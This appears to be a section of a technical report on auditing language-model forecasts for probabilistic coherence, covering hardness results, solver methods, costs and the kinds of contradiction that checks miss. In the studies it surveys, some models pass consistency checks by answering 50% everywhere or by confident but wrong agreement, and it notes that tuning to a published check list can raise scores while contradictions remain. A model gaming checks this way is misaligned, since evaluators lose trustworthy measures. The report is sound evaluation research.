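When a search for violated bounds finds nothing, an auditor who wants a definite answer must check whether any distribution over the atoms reproduces every forecast. Logicians call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. According to Finger, George Boole posed it first, and several people rediscovered it before Nils Nilsson introduced it to AI researchers in 1986. No known method solves it quickly in every case, but some methods work on large question sets with a favourable structure.

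### Why exact checking is hard

The first difficulty is working out which atoms exist. Suppose someone writes 200 statements about the 51 state contests, each of the form "the Democrats win Ohio, or lose Florida, or win Texas", and asks a model for the probability that all 200 are true. An answer of 100% is coherent if and only if at least one pattern of results makes every statement true. Deciding whether such a pattern exists is the satisfiability problem, or SAT.

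Exact checking is NP-hard, because a program that could quickly check any set of forecasts for coherence could also solve SAT quickly. SAT is the best-known NP-complete problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check a proposed proof of "yes", and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

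Fortnow, Kilian and colleagues (2003), in *Betting Boolean-Style*, give nearly the same argument for a betting market, using one ticket priced at 0.50. They also answer an obvious objection, that nobody sensible would pay 0.50 for a ticket on something impossible. Their device works for forecasts too. Take two unrelated events, rain in Paris and rain in Tokyo, and ask the model two questions:

- Will it rain in Paris and all 200 statements be true, or will it stay dry in Paris and rain in Tokyo?
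- Will it rain in Paris and all 200 statements be true, or will it stay dry in both cities?

Suppose the model gives 60% to each of two events, and both events happen only if all 200 statements are true. If the statements can't all be true, the events exclude each other, and the forecasts are as contradictory as giving each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election. If the statements can all be true, the forecasts are coherent, because there could be a 20% chance that both events happen and a 40% chance that each happens alone. Neither forecast looks odd, so the auditor has to solve a satisfiability (SAT) problem to tell the two cases apart.

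Finger credits Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou with proving in 1988 that checking coherence is NP-complete even for some kinds of statement for which SAT is easy. Questions about single events and pairs of events are enough to make the problem this hard. In one example, each radio station will use one of three frequencies, and neighbouring stations interfere if they share one. The model gives a probability of 1/3 that a station will use any given frequency, and 0 that a station will use two at once or that two neighbours will use the same one.

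If these forecasts are coherent, every atom with positive weight assigns each station exactly one frequency and never assigns neighbours the same one, so it is a frequency plan without interference. Conversely, if one such plan exists, rotating its three frequencies gives two more, and giving each of the three plans a weight of 1/3 reproduces all the forecasts. The forecasts are therefore coherent exactly when a plan exists. Deciding whether one exists is the NP-complete problem of colouring a network with three colours so that no neighbours match. If four stations all interfere with one another, the contradiction is easy to find, because at most one of them can use a given frequency, yet the probabilities that each uses it sum to 4/3. With hundreds of stations, there may be no small group that reveals a contradiction.

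Fortnow and colleagues prove another hardness result for conjunctions of at most two events or their negations, but it concerns orders that an auctioneer must accept whole or reject. That problem is probably harder than anything in NP, since even checking a proposed answer is difficult. The result doesn't apply to checking coherence, because an auditor may stake any fraction of a ticket.

The number of atoms is a poor guide to the difficulty. Ten horses can finish a race in 3,628,800 orders, but a model's 100 forecasts of the form "horse A finishes third" are coherent if and only if they sum to 1 for each horse and for each position, which takes 20 additions to check. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) shows that for questions of the form "horse A beats horse B", the corresponding problem for a betting market is NP-hard. It also shows that a common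 type of automated market maker faces an even harder problem with the finishing positions. Unlike an auditor, who needs to know only whether some distribution fits the forecasts, the market maker has to compute exact prices from one particular distribution over all the orders, which amounts to a counting problem.

All these results describe the worst case. Fortnow and colleagues note that most instances of an NP-hard problem may be easy, so an auditor should at least try exact checking.

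### A short proof that forecasts are coherent

Any coherent set of k forecasts can be reproduced by a distribution on at most k + 1 atoms. If a distribution reproduces the forecasts using more atoms than that, its weights satisfy k + 1 equations, one for each forecast and one requiring the weights to sum to 1. Because there are more weights than equations, we can shift the weights while keeping every equation true. We shift them until one reaches zero, drop that atom, and repeat until at most k + 1 atoms remain.

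For 10,000 questions, the proof therefore needs at most 10,001 atoms. Stored as yes-or-no answers, they take up about 12.5 megabytes, whereas the full matrix for the 51 state contests would take up petabytes. Anyone can check the proof by confirming that each atom is possible and computing the weighted averages, but finding the right atoms is hard.

In *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria*, Preto, Fermé and Finger (2022) prove the same limit for forecasts about how a game will end, where finding even one atom can be hard. They also use a coherence test to find which answers to a further question would fit the existing forecasts. The auditor tests whether a probability of at least 0.5 would be coherent, then tries 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the result, halving the interval each time. Ten tests locate the upper end of the range to within 0.001, and ten more locate the lower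 end.

Incoherence has no proof that is as easy to check. A Dutch book is a short list of bets, but verifying it requires showing that the bets don't lose money in any atom. For tree, Bonferroni and cycle bounds, a general argument covers every atom at once. For an arbitrary list of bets, checking for a losing atom can be as hard as SAT.

### Adding one useful atom at a time

Column generation solves the linear program without writing out the matrix M. It begins with a few columns and adds others only when they help. Finger's version runs as follows:

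1. Start with k + 1 patterns of answers that reproduce the forecasts, whether or not the patterns are logically possible.
2. Solve a linear program that puts as little weight as it can on impossible patterns. If that weight is zero, the forecasts are coherent.
3. Otherwise, take the scores that the linear program computes along with its solution. They give every pattern a total, and only a pattern with a positive total can reduce the weight on impossible ones.
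4. Have a SAT solver look for a possible pattern with a positive total. If there is none, the forecasts are incoherent. If there is one, add it and return to step 2.

In the doctor's example, each of three genes has a probability of 60%, and every patient must carry at least two. The method starts with four nested patterns: no genes, gene 1, genes 1 and 2, and all three. Putting 60% on all three genes and 40% on none gives the right probability for each gene, but a patient with none of the genes is impossible. The table shows one way the method can continue. Its last column gives the distance from the stated forecasts to the nearest mixture of the possible atoms found so far.

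| Round | Atom added | Weight on impossible patterns | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | Genes 1 and 3 only | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Genes 2 and 3 only | 0.10 | 0.067 |
| 3 | None found | 0.10 | 0.067 |

In round 1, the scores favour patterns without gene 2, and the solver returns the only one the hypothesis allows. Adding it does not by itself reduce the weight on impossible patterns, because every possible pattern found so far includes gene 1. Round 2 adds a possible pattern without gene 1, and the weight on impossible patterns drops to 0.10. In round 3, a pattern's total is 1 minus half its number of genes. This is positive only for patients with fewer than two genes, whom the hypothesis rules out, so the method stops and reports incoherence. The last scores also give the familiar Dutch book, with equal stakes on all three genes.

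Each round requires solving an NP-hard problem, but modern SAT solvers handle many large problems of this kind. Finger proves that the method always finishes, but warns that the number of rounds has no polynomial limit and could in principle grow as 2ᵏ.

Constraint generation approximates the coherent polytope from outside, so its D is a lower bound on the arbitrage profit. Column generation approximates the polytope from inside, using mixtures of possible atoms. Every such mixture is coherent, so the distance in the table is an upper bound. An auditor who runs both can stop before either method finishes, once the two bounds differ by less than 0.005, the most that rounding to whole percentages can contribute.

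### The basketball market

Kroer and colleagues combined the two approaches in a program that sets prices for bets on the 2010 US college basketball tournament. Sixty-four teams play 63 games, so there are 2⁶³ atoms, or about 9 × 10¹⁸. Their market had about 5,000 kinds of ticket.

They describe the atoms by rules instead of listing them. Suppose there are 14 tickets, one for each number of games from 0 to 6 that Duke or Cornell might win. In an atom, each ticket pays 0 or 1. One rule requires exactly one of Duke's seven tickets to pay, and another does the same for Cornell. The two teams would meet in the fifth round if both got that far, so a third rule allows at most one of them to win five games or more. Exactly the 45 possible atoms satisfy all three rules. An integer-programming solver, which optimises a linear quantity over whole-number solutions, can then find the best atom for any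 set of scores.

The program removes contradictions from a set of prices using the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which Marguerite Frank and Philip Wolfe published in 1956. In the version that Kroer and colleagues use, the program keeps a list of atoms and repeats three steps. It finds the mixture of listed atoms closest to the stated prices, uses the solver to find the atom farthest in the direction from that mixture towards the prices, and adds that atom to the list.

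The forecasts of 60% for each of two parties give a small example, using straight-line distance. The program starts with only the atom (1, 0), in which the Democrats win. The direction from there to the forecasts (0.6, 0.6) is (−0.4, 0.6). The atom (0, 1), in which the Republicans win, scores highest in this direction, at 0.6, so the program adds it. The closest mixture of the two atoms is (0.5, 0.5), and the direction from it to the forecasts is (0.1, 0.1). No atom scores higher in this direction than the mixture's own 0.1, so (0.5, 0.5) is the nearest coherent point. The program found it without listing the atom in which neither party wins.

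Kroer and colleagues measure distance in a way that matches their market's pricing formula. They also show that the program can be useful before it reaches the nearest point. Each solver call gives an upper limit on how much closer to the prices any coherent point could be than the current mixture. Once that limit is smaller than the current mixture's distance from the prices, the matching trade has a guaranteed profit, which proves that the prices are incoherent.

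They tested the program by replaying 63,689 real bets, with a limit of 30 minutes for each attempt. No attempt finished in time until 45 of the 63 games had been played. From then on, the median gain in accuracy over constraint generation alone, measured by a logarithmic score, was 38% for the basic questions, such as how many games a team would win. The solver took most of the running time.

These results are less impressive than the figure of 2⁶³ suggests. With 18 games left, at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 atoms were still possible, few enough to list. At the full size, the program quickly completed its first stage, which finds, for each ticket, one atom where it pays and another where it doesn't. Single searches among 2⁶³ atoms were therefore practical, but the long series of searches needed to find the nearest coherent point was not. An auditor has some advantages, such as newer solvers and a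 fixed table of forecasts that a computer can work on for days, but nobody has shown how much larger a problem these make feasible.

### Splitting the question set

Most large question sets can be split into unrelated parts, which an auditor can check separately. The arbitrage profit for the whole set is the largest profit found in any part. For a thousand unrelated groups of ten questions, the auditor solves a thousand small linear programs with at most 1,024 atoms each.

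Parts that overlap a little can also be split. Suppose the model has forecast the results in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Ohio, along with the pairs Michigan–Pennsylvania and Pennsylvania–Ohio. The auditor looks for one distribution over the four results of the first pair and another over the four results of the second, and requires both to give Pennsylvania the same probability. If such distributions exist, this formula joins them into a distribution over all three states:

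P(m, p, o) = P(m, p) × P(p, o) / P(p),

where m, p and o are the results in the three states, and the probability is zero wherever P(p) is zero. The formula makes Michigan and Ohio independent once Pennsylvania's result is known. The auditor isn't assuming that this is true, or that the model believes it. Coherence requires only that some joint distribution exist, and the formula supplies one.

The same construction works whenever the questions fit into overlapping clusters that form a tree, with each shared event appearing in a connected part of the tree. Fifty states in a chain, with forecasts only for neighbours, need 49 × 4 = 196 unknown probabilities instead of 2⁵⁰. The amount of computation depends mostly on the largest cluster, because a cluster of c yes-or-no events has up to 2ᶜ combinations. Ten events have at most 1,024 combinations, which is easy to handle, but thirty can have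 about a billion.

*Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Laskey, Sun and colleagues, 2018) describes how to use such trees to run betting markets on related events. They report that their method easily supported live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with over 10,000. One example, from the public science and technology market SciCast, has 18 questions on subjects such as Arctic ice, the sardine catch and invasive insects. A full joint distribution over them would need over 200 billion probabilities, but their network needs about 1,500, and no cluster in its tree has more than four questions.

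These markets maintain their own coherent distribution and don't test other forecasts, so the figures show only that maintaining such a distribution is feasible at that size. The links in their network also represent judgments about which events influence each other. An auditor would link events only where a question or logical relation involves them together, which could produce more or fewer links.

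A few questions can make the clusters in a tree much larger. "Will the Republicans win nationally?", for example, depends on all 51 contests and would put them into one cluster. Keeping a running total of electoral votes avoids this, because the total after each contest depends only on the total before it and the result of that contest. With 539 possible totals and two results per contest, the national question needs about 55,000 unknowns. Forecasts for many scattered pairs of states would enlarge the clusters again. SciCast had the same difficulty when users wanted to link distant questions, and it required larger minimum bets for links that needed more computation.

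### Groups of at most k questions

If the whole set is too tangled for any of these methods, the auditor can check small groups exactly. Dragonevskiy arranges such checks in a ladder. Let Aₖ be the largest arbitrage profit that a bettor can make using some permitted group of at most k questions. Then

A₂ ≤ A₃ ≤ A₄ ≤ … ≤ A,

where A is the arbitrage profit for the whole set. Each step allows the bettor more groups, so the profit can't fall, and it reaches A when k equals the number of questions. The doctor's forecasts pass at k = 2 and fail at k = 3.

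Dragonevskiy states that for any fixed k, a computer can check in polynomial time whether Aₖ exceeds a given limit. The proof is that there are only polynomially many groups of k questions, and each needs a linear program with at most 2ᵏ patterns of answers.

This proof assumes that the auditor knows which of the 2ᵏ patterns are possible. The two questions about rain and the 200 statements form a group of only two, but to write down its linear program, the auditor must know whether both answers can be yes, which is a SAT problem. So checking a group can still be hard at k = 2, because preparing the input is hard.

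In many audits the preparation is easy. If the questions concern one number, the table of bins shows every pattern. If each question combines at most three base events and the base events are unrelated, a group of three questions involves at most nine events, and a program can check all 512 combinations of true and false. Dragonevskiy's groups come from known rules of inference, such as the rule that a conjunction implies its parts, and each rule has its own list of patterns. Other facts about the same events may exclude some of these patterns, so an audit that relies on the rule alone can miss contradictions.

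A check that runs in polynomial time can also take very long. Suppose a computer can check a million groups of questions a second. For 10,000 questions, checking every group of three would take about two days, but checking every group of four would take 13 years. In practice the auditor would check only groups whose questions are known to be related, so the audit again depends on the search for relations.

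### What 10,000 questions would cost

A large audit incurs costs for asking the model questions, finding the relations between them and solving for contradictions. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) reports the first of these costs for each run. Potash asked seven models the same 1,590 questions, with each question in a separate session. The questions gave the model short records, such as an inspection log, and asked for a probability. The section "Studies that test small groups of related questions" covers the results.

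The table scales these costs in proportion. The third column assumes one call for each of 10,000 questions. The last column assumes three wordings of each question and five repeats of each wording, for a total of 150,000 calls, so that the auditor can average out random variation.

| Model | Potash's run | 10,000 calls | 150,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.62 | $3 | $49 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $4 | $25 | $380 |
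| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $15 | $94 | $1,400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $18 | $113 | $1,700 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $53 | $330 | $5,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | $54 | $340 | $5,100 |
| Grok 4.7 | $70 | $440 | $6,600 |

The scaled figures are adjusted for the 300 extra prompts in the Haiku run. Much of the spread comes from how long the models reason before answering. GPT-6.1 Sol used about 400 reasoning tokens per answer and DeepSeek V4-Pro about 16,900. Real forecasting questions may cost more, especially if the model searches the web first.

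An auditor who wants a forecast for every event and every pair of events can cover only 140 events with ten thousand questions.

The cost of finding relations is less certain, so the figures here are estimates. If the auditor wrote the questions with known relations, it is close to zero. For an existing catalogue, suppose that judging one pair costs as much as one of Potash's calls to GPT-6.1 Sol, about a quarter of a cent. Comparing each question with its 20 most similar candidates would then cost about $500 for up to 200,000 pairs. Comparing all 50 million pairs would cost about $126,000, or $16,000 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Giving the model all 20 candidates together, as Gebele and Matthes did, should cost less than judging them in pairs.

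Human review costs more than the model calls here. If the search returned 5,000 relations and a person took two minutes to read the rules for each, the review would take 167 hours. At $40 an hour, it would cost about $6,700, slightly more than the cost of 150,000 calls to the most expensive model in the table. The auditor can avoid most of this expense by running the solver first and reading the rules only for relations that produce a contradiction. If there were 300 of these, the review would take ten hours and cost $400.

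Solving is usually the cheapest part. One computer should solve thousands of small linear programs, or a tree with modest clusters, in minutes or hours. If hundreds of questions are densely linked, an exact solver may run for days without finishing, and the auditor has to settle for upper and lower bounds on the arbitrage profit. When the relations are known in advance, most of the cost is model calls. With a catalogue and a cheap model, most of it is finding and checking relations.

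## Contradictions that the checks miss

An audit produces a false negative when it finds no violation in an incoherent set of forecasts. Solving the exact linear program for the whole question set eliminates some false negatives, but others remain however much computing the auditor does.

| Why the error passes | Would the exact linear program find it? |
|---|---|
| The checks look at too few questions at once | Yes |
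| The checks cover only some kinds of inequality | Yes |
| The auditor ignores small violations | Yes, if they add up to a large one |
| Nobody identified the logical relation | No |
| The answers are wrong but coherent | No |

### Three factories at 50% each

Suppose a model gives each of three companies a 50% chance of building a factory in a certain town, and a 0% chance that any two of them both build. The forecasts for any two companies are coherent and imply that exactly one of them will build. But if no two can both build, the three chances can sum to at most 100%, and here they sum to 150%. The arbitrage profit is 1/12, or about 0.083.

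No check on a pair of companies can find this contradiction, because any five of the six forecasts are coherent. For example, without the forecast for the first company, the other five fit a forecaster who is sure that the first company won't build and thinks the other two are equally likely to build.

*Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells a story with the same structure, which the mathematician Ernst Specker published in 1960. A seer shows his daughter's suitors three closed boxes, each of which may hold a gem. Whichever two boxes the suitors have to open, one holds a gem and the other is empty. No arrangement of gems could guarantee this, because at least two of the three boxes must match. But nobody who opens only two boxes can tell that the pattern is impossible.

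The puzzle extends to any odd number n of boxes arranged in a ring, where people may open only neighbouring boxes. The equivalent for forecasts is a ring of n events, each with a 50% chance, in which neighbouring events have a 0% chance of happening together. These 2n forecasts are incoherent, but removing any one makes the rest coherent. With 21 events, an auditor could check every group of 41 questions exactly and find no contradiction, although the cycle search described earlier would find it at once.

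The arbitrage profit for such a ring is 1/(4n), which is only about 0.012 for 21 events. More generally, if removing any one of m forecasts eliminates the contradiction among them, the arbitrage profit can't exceed 1/m. The smallest bet in the best set of bets uses at most 1/m of the total stake, so it earns at most 1/m. If the total profit were larger than 1/m, the other bets would still guarantee a gain without it, which is impossible because the remaining forecasts are coherent. A contradiction that needs more than 200 questions to appear is therefore smaller than the 0.005 that rounding to whole percentages can cause.

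Contradictions among three questions are more serious and occur in practice. In one of the more incoherent sets of answers that Andrews and Sarkar collected, the model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the neighbouring range, and 81.67% for the two ranges combined. No two of these forecasts conflict, but the first two sum to 78.33% when they should sum to 81.67%. The arbitrage profit is about 0.011.

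### Gaps between the bounds

An auditor can also look at enough questions and still lack the right inequality. Suppose a model gives these six forecasts:

| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 |
| C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.5 |
| B and C | 0 |

Each pair forecast is within its limits. But the forecasts for "A and B" and "A and C" imply that A always happens together with both B and C. B and C should therefore also happen together, yet the model gives "B and C" a probability of zero.

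A bettor can sell a quarter of a ticket on each of "A and B" and "A and C", and buy a quarter of a ticket on each of A and "B and C". This brings in 0.125 up front, and the tickets bought always pay out at least as much as the tickets sold, so the arbitrage profit is 0.125. A program that looks for tree and Bonferroni violations only where the model has forecast a union will miss this contradiction, because none of the questions asked about a union.

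If the auditor adds the question "A or B or C", the tree centred on A limits the answer to at most 0.5, while the Bonferroni bound for B and C requires at least 1. Every answer violates at least one of these bounds, and an answer of 0.75 violates both by 0.25. The auditor could also compare the two bounds without asking the question, but would have to do so for every promising group of events.

The arbitrage profit stays at 0.125 for any answer from 0.5 to 1, so the new question makes the contradiction easier to find without making it larger. An answer of 0.3 would raise the profit to 0.175. No answer can lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new question.

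Many studies check forecasts against short lists of rules. *From Prompts to Posteriors* tests for Dutch books when a model prices two descriptions of the same event, two events where one includes the other, or an event and its complement. The six forecasts above and those about the factories would pass all three tests.

Adding more families of bounds catches more contradictions, but not all of them. Suppose a model gives the Democrats a 50% chance in each of five states and a 17% chance of winning both states in any pair. These forecasts pass every tree, Bonferroni and cycle test, and the forecasts for any four of the states are coherent. But together, the five state forecasts imply that the Democrats win 2.5 states on average. Winning two states means winning one pair, and winning three means winning three pairs, so they must win at least two pairs on average. The ten pair forecasts sum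 to only 1.7, so the full set is incoherent, with an arbitrage profit of 0.015.

The Dawson–Sankoff bound does catch this error, since it puts the chance of winning at least one state at 110% or more. It misses other errors, such as the earlier forecast of 0.79 for a union whose true maximum was 0.784. That error matters little, because lowering one forecast by 0.006 removes it. But unless someone finds a fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, no collection of bounds that can be searched quickly will catch every contradiction in every question set.

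Passing one check is also weak evidence that a model will pass the others. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to be more consistent under negation and paraphrase, the answers improved on those two checks but not reliably on the rest. A developer who tunes a model to pass a published list of checks will raise its score even if contradictions outside the list remain.

### Small errors that add up

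A model might forecast the chance that two countries will sign a trade agreement by the end of each of 21 successive months, with its forecasts falling by 0.009 per month, from 0.50 to 0.32. The forecasts should never fall, because an agreement signed by one deadline is also signed by every later one.

If the auditor ignores violations smaller than 0.01, all 20 comparisons between neighbouring months pass. But the first forecast is 0.18 higher than the last, and a bettor who buys the last and sells the first is guaranteed a profit of 0.09 per unit staked. Comparing all 210 pairs of months would reveal the contradiction, as would solving one linear program for the whole chain.

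Dragonevskiy proves a general limit on how far such errors can build up. Consider an argument with n steps, each of which relies on up to m extra assumptions. If every assumption has a probability of at least 1 − ε and the auditor tolerates an error of δ per step, the conclusion can be less likely than the starting point by at most

n(mε + δ).

The chain of months has no extra assumptions, so the limit is 20 × 0.009 = 0.18. In a ten-step argument with one 98% assumption per step and a tolerance of 0.01, the probability could fall by 0.30, of which 0.20 reflects real doubt about the assumptions and 0.10 is error that the tolerance allows.

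Paleka and colleagues set their tolerance using a different measure of profit, in which the bettor trades with a market maker whose prices move with each purchase. It gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation score about 0.01, the tolerance they chose. Forecasts of 89% and 1% score about 0.057, although both pairs miss the required total of 100% by ten percentage points.

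The checks need some threshold for counting a violation, and the one chosen corresponds to giving the two main parties a combined 110% chance of winning the presidency. This is lenient for probabilities near 50%. If each of six events implies the next, their probabilities should never fall along the chain, yet the forecasts could drop nine points at each step, from 72.5% to 27.5%, and every consecutive pair would pass.

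### The cost of a stricter tolerance

A tolerance of zero would catch all these errors but raise many false alarms. Rounding is the easier problem because it never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can't create a case where an event is rated more likely than another that it implies. It can change sums, though, as when 50.5% and 49.5% become 51% and 50%, which add up to 101%.

Random variation between runs is harder to deal with. Suppose each answer is normally distributed around the model's average answer, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The auditor checks 10,000 pairs in which one event implies the other, and the model's average answers to the two questions are equal, so any violation is noise. The table shows the tolerance needed to limit false alarms and the chance of detecting a real contradiction, in which the average answer for the first event is 0.10 higher than for the event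 it implies.

| False alarms allowed | Tolerance | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| About 500 in 10,000 checks | 0.047 | 97% |
| A 5% chance of even one | 0.125 | 19% |
| A 5% chance of even one, averaging 16 runs | 0.031 | Almost 100% |

With one run per question, a standard strict enough to guard against any false alarm misses four out of five contradictions of this size. Averaging 16 runs per question solves the problem, but it takes fewer runs to apply the looser standard first and repeat only the questions that raise an alarm.

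The right tolerance depends on the model. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, each question five times, and 95% of the answers were the same every time. An auditor needs to allow for little random variation in such a model. Rewording a question can also change the answer, and repeating the same wording doesn't average out that effect.

A single test of the whole question set would avoid setting thousands of separate tolerances. *Inference for Large-Scale Linear Systems with Known Coefficients* (Fang, Shaikh and colleagues, 2020) develops a test of whether noisy estimates fit a system of linear equations whose unknowns can't be negative. Coherence has this form, because the forecasts must equal Mπ for some distribution π. The test uses a linear program to find the largest violation, then repeats the calculation on resampled data to estimate how large a violation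 could arise from noise alone.

The theory behind the test requires the number of runs to be large compared with the square of the number of equations. For 100 questions, that would mean well over 10,000 runs of the whole set, so the test suits small groups of questions better than a large catalogue.

Combining results from different kinds of questions can also hide contradictions. Dragonevskiy measured the arbitrage profit on hundreds of small groups of statements, and for the open model Qwen2.5-7B the median was 0.0001. But a later breakdown of the tests based on negation and paraphrase found medians of about 0.43 for comparisons of mountain heights and 0.48 for river lengths, out of a maximum of 0.5. The model had easily passed many other tests, including those on capital cities, and these pulled the overall median down. An auditor who reports results for each topic, along with the largest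 profit found, is less likely to miss a cluster of contradictions like this.

### Relations that nobody identified

Suppose a model gives a 35% probability that Liverpool will win the Premier League in 2027 and a 30% probability that a club from outside London will win the English men's football title that year. Liverpool is outside London, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. But the two questions share few words, so a search for similar texts might never pair them.

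If the auditor doesn't know about the relation, the matrix M has a column for the impossible case in which Liverpool wins and the title stays in London. With that column included, the two forecasts are coherent, and the exact linear program returns a profit of zero instead of 0.025.

A contradiction can also go undetected when the auditor records only part of a relation. If two questions are equivalent but the auditor records only that the first implies the second, forecasts of 20% for the first and 50% for the second will pass.

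A count of contradictions is a minimum when the checks can miss some. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) took 700 random facts from the English Wikipedia and used an AI system to search the rest of the encyclopedia for contradictions. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed contradictions for 23 of them, or 3.3% of the 700. The paper calls this a lower bound because the system may have missed others. Checking the flagged facts by hand removed false alarms but could not find contradictions that the search had missed.

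### Wrong answers that fit together

Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster that answers 50% to every question will pass their checks for negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. The expected evidence check requires the chance of an event to equal the average of its chances with and without a second event, weighted by how likely each case is. By the same arithmetic, this forecaster passes seven of their ten checks in all and fails three, including the multiplication rule for conditional questions.

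A richer question set exposes the 50% forecaster more clearly. Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's return into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that can be built from them. Answering 50% each time would give an arbitrage profit of 0.25, because the probabilities of the four ranges alone would sum to 200%.

This failure can arise in training. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a smaller model, to reduce the profit a bettor could make from its probabilities for negations and for the same question in different formats. Two of the four runs became more coherent but did no better than chance on questions that required a short chain of reasoning. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. Either every probability was 50%, or the probabilities were extreme and agreed with one another but not with the facts. Adding a penalty for errors on statements with known answers helped, and eight of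 ten runs then met the standard for stability.

Confidence can also make a model look coherent, because a model that always answers 0% or 100% can pass many tests as long as it never contradicts itself. Dragonevskiy scored how far each answer was from 50%, on a scale from 0 (an answer of 50%) to 1 (complete certainty). Qwen2.5-7B scored close to 1 almost everywhere, including on invented subjects it could know nothing about. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the apparent improvement in coherence with model size was growing overconfidence.

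A software error in Dragonevskiy's first run produced another example. One answer option began with the same letters as the Russian word for "true", so the program recorded the answers the wrong way round. Reversing every answer turns 70% and 30% into 30% and 70%, which still sum to 100%, so a negation check can't detect the error. A filter for unusable answers also missed it. Dragonevskiy found it by comparing the same statements across formats.

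Comparing formats reveals an error only if it affects some formats and not others. To find errors that are the same in every format, an auditor needs questions with known answers.

### Estimating how much the checks miss

An auditor can estimate the miss rate by planting contradictions. The auditor chooses a distribution over the atoms, computes a coherent set of forecasts from it, and then changes some of them. The exact linear program confirms that the new set is incoherent and measures by how much. The auditor runs the faster checks on many such sets and counts those that pass.

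The result depends on which errors the auditor plants. A large change to one forecast usually breaks a simple rule, but a small error spread over fifteen forecasts, as in the five-state example, may break none of the rules the auditor checks. A fair test would plant errors of the same size and pattern as those that exact checks have found in the model's own answers.

When a language model is the checker, detection can vary widely from model to model. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) tested ten models on contradictory statements about the positions of objects on an invented map, in 380 trials. Llama-3-8B noticed the contradiction in 9% of trials, GPT-4o in 15% and o4-mini in 99%. These are older models, and the statements contained no probabilities, so the figures don't apply to forecasts.

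Errors are also more common in tests with planted errors than in real work, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they are. *MedPhysBench* (2026) tests whether language models can spot mistakes in medical physics calculations, and half of its items contain a planted error. If only 1% of real calculations were wrong and the measured detection and false-alarm rates still held, then for seven of the models, at most 9% of alarms would be correct. Most of the planted errors were large, so the models may catch small errors less often than the detection rates suggest.

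The other approach uses the model's real answers. The auditor picks groups of related questions with at most ten underlying events, so each group has at most 1,024 atoms, and runs both the quick checks and the exact linear program on each group. Suppose the exact program finds a profit above 0.005 in 120 of 500 groups, and the quick checks miss 30 of those 120. The estimated miss rate is then 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 18% to 33%.

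The groups have to be chosen using the known relations. If a catalogue of 10,000 questions contains 5,000 related pairs, only about one in 220 random groups of ten will include a related pair. This method also can't count contradictions that appear only in larger groups, such as the ring of 21 events, or those that depend on unknown relations.

The auditor can estimate the number of unknown relations by comparing the results of two different searches. If one finds 400 relations, the other finds 300, and 240 appear in both lists, the second search has found 60% of what the first found. If it also finds 60% of all relations, there are about 500 in total, of which 40 appear in neither list. The true number is probably higher, because relations that are hard to find with one search are often hard to find with the other. The auditor could get a second estimate by planting pairs of questions with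 a known relation in the catalogue and counting how many the searches find.

No published study appears to report how often consistency checks on language model forecasts miss contradictions. Kroer and colleagues compared constraints that take little compute with exact correction in the same betting market. They measured the gain in accuracy but did not measure how often prices that satisfied the constraints were still incoherent.

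Andrews and Sarkar come closest to measuring how often incoherent sets pass a check. They asked 14 questions about each of two stocks, then added 16 about both stocks together, which raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.00244. Even an exact check of the separate questions would have missed this increase. But the figure is an average amount of incoherence, not the share of incoherent sets that passed, and it comes from one model and one kind of question.

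## Studies that test small groups of related questions

Most tests of language model forecasters use small groups of related questions and check one rule per group. These tests need little compute and no search for violated bounds, and they make it easy to compare models within a study. Failure rates are harder to compare across studies because each study uses its own questions, rules and definition of a violation.

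### The first tests

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) wanted to find errors in systems whose answers people can't verify, and forecasting was one of their three test cases. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 380 problems that each needed several related answers. Some tested negation or paraphrase. In others, the models predicted the same quantity for five different years, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't get slower over time. The rest tested Bayes' rule, by which P(A given B) × P(B) must equal P(B given A) × P(A), because both products are the probability that A and B both happen. They scored each problem from 0 to 1 and counted scores above 0.2 as strong violations.

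| Rule | Problems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4, prompted about negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Order over time | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% | Not tested |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 except on Bayes' rule, and the scoring partly explains that exception. The Bayes' rule score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of 0.04 was enough for a strong violation, whereas the two probabilities in a negation pair had to add up to more than 20 percentage points above or below 100%.

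Fluri and colleagues asked the identical question four times in one run, and the results suggest that random variation explained less than a fifth of the strong violations. They also tried to reduce violations with a prompt that told GPT-4 to write out the opposite question and then answer both (last column). Strong negation violations fell from 19 to 5, but paraphrase violations rose from 13 to 18 and Bayes violations from 30 to 35. The two increases are small enough to be chance, but they give no sign that consistency on one rule carries over to others.

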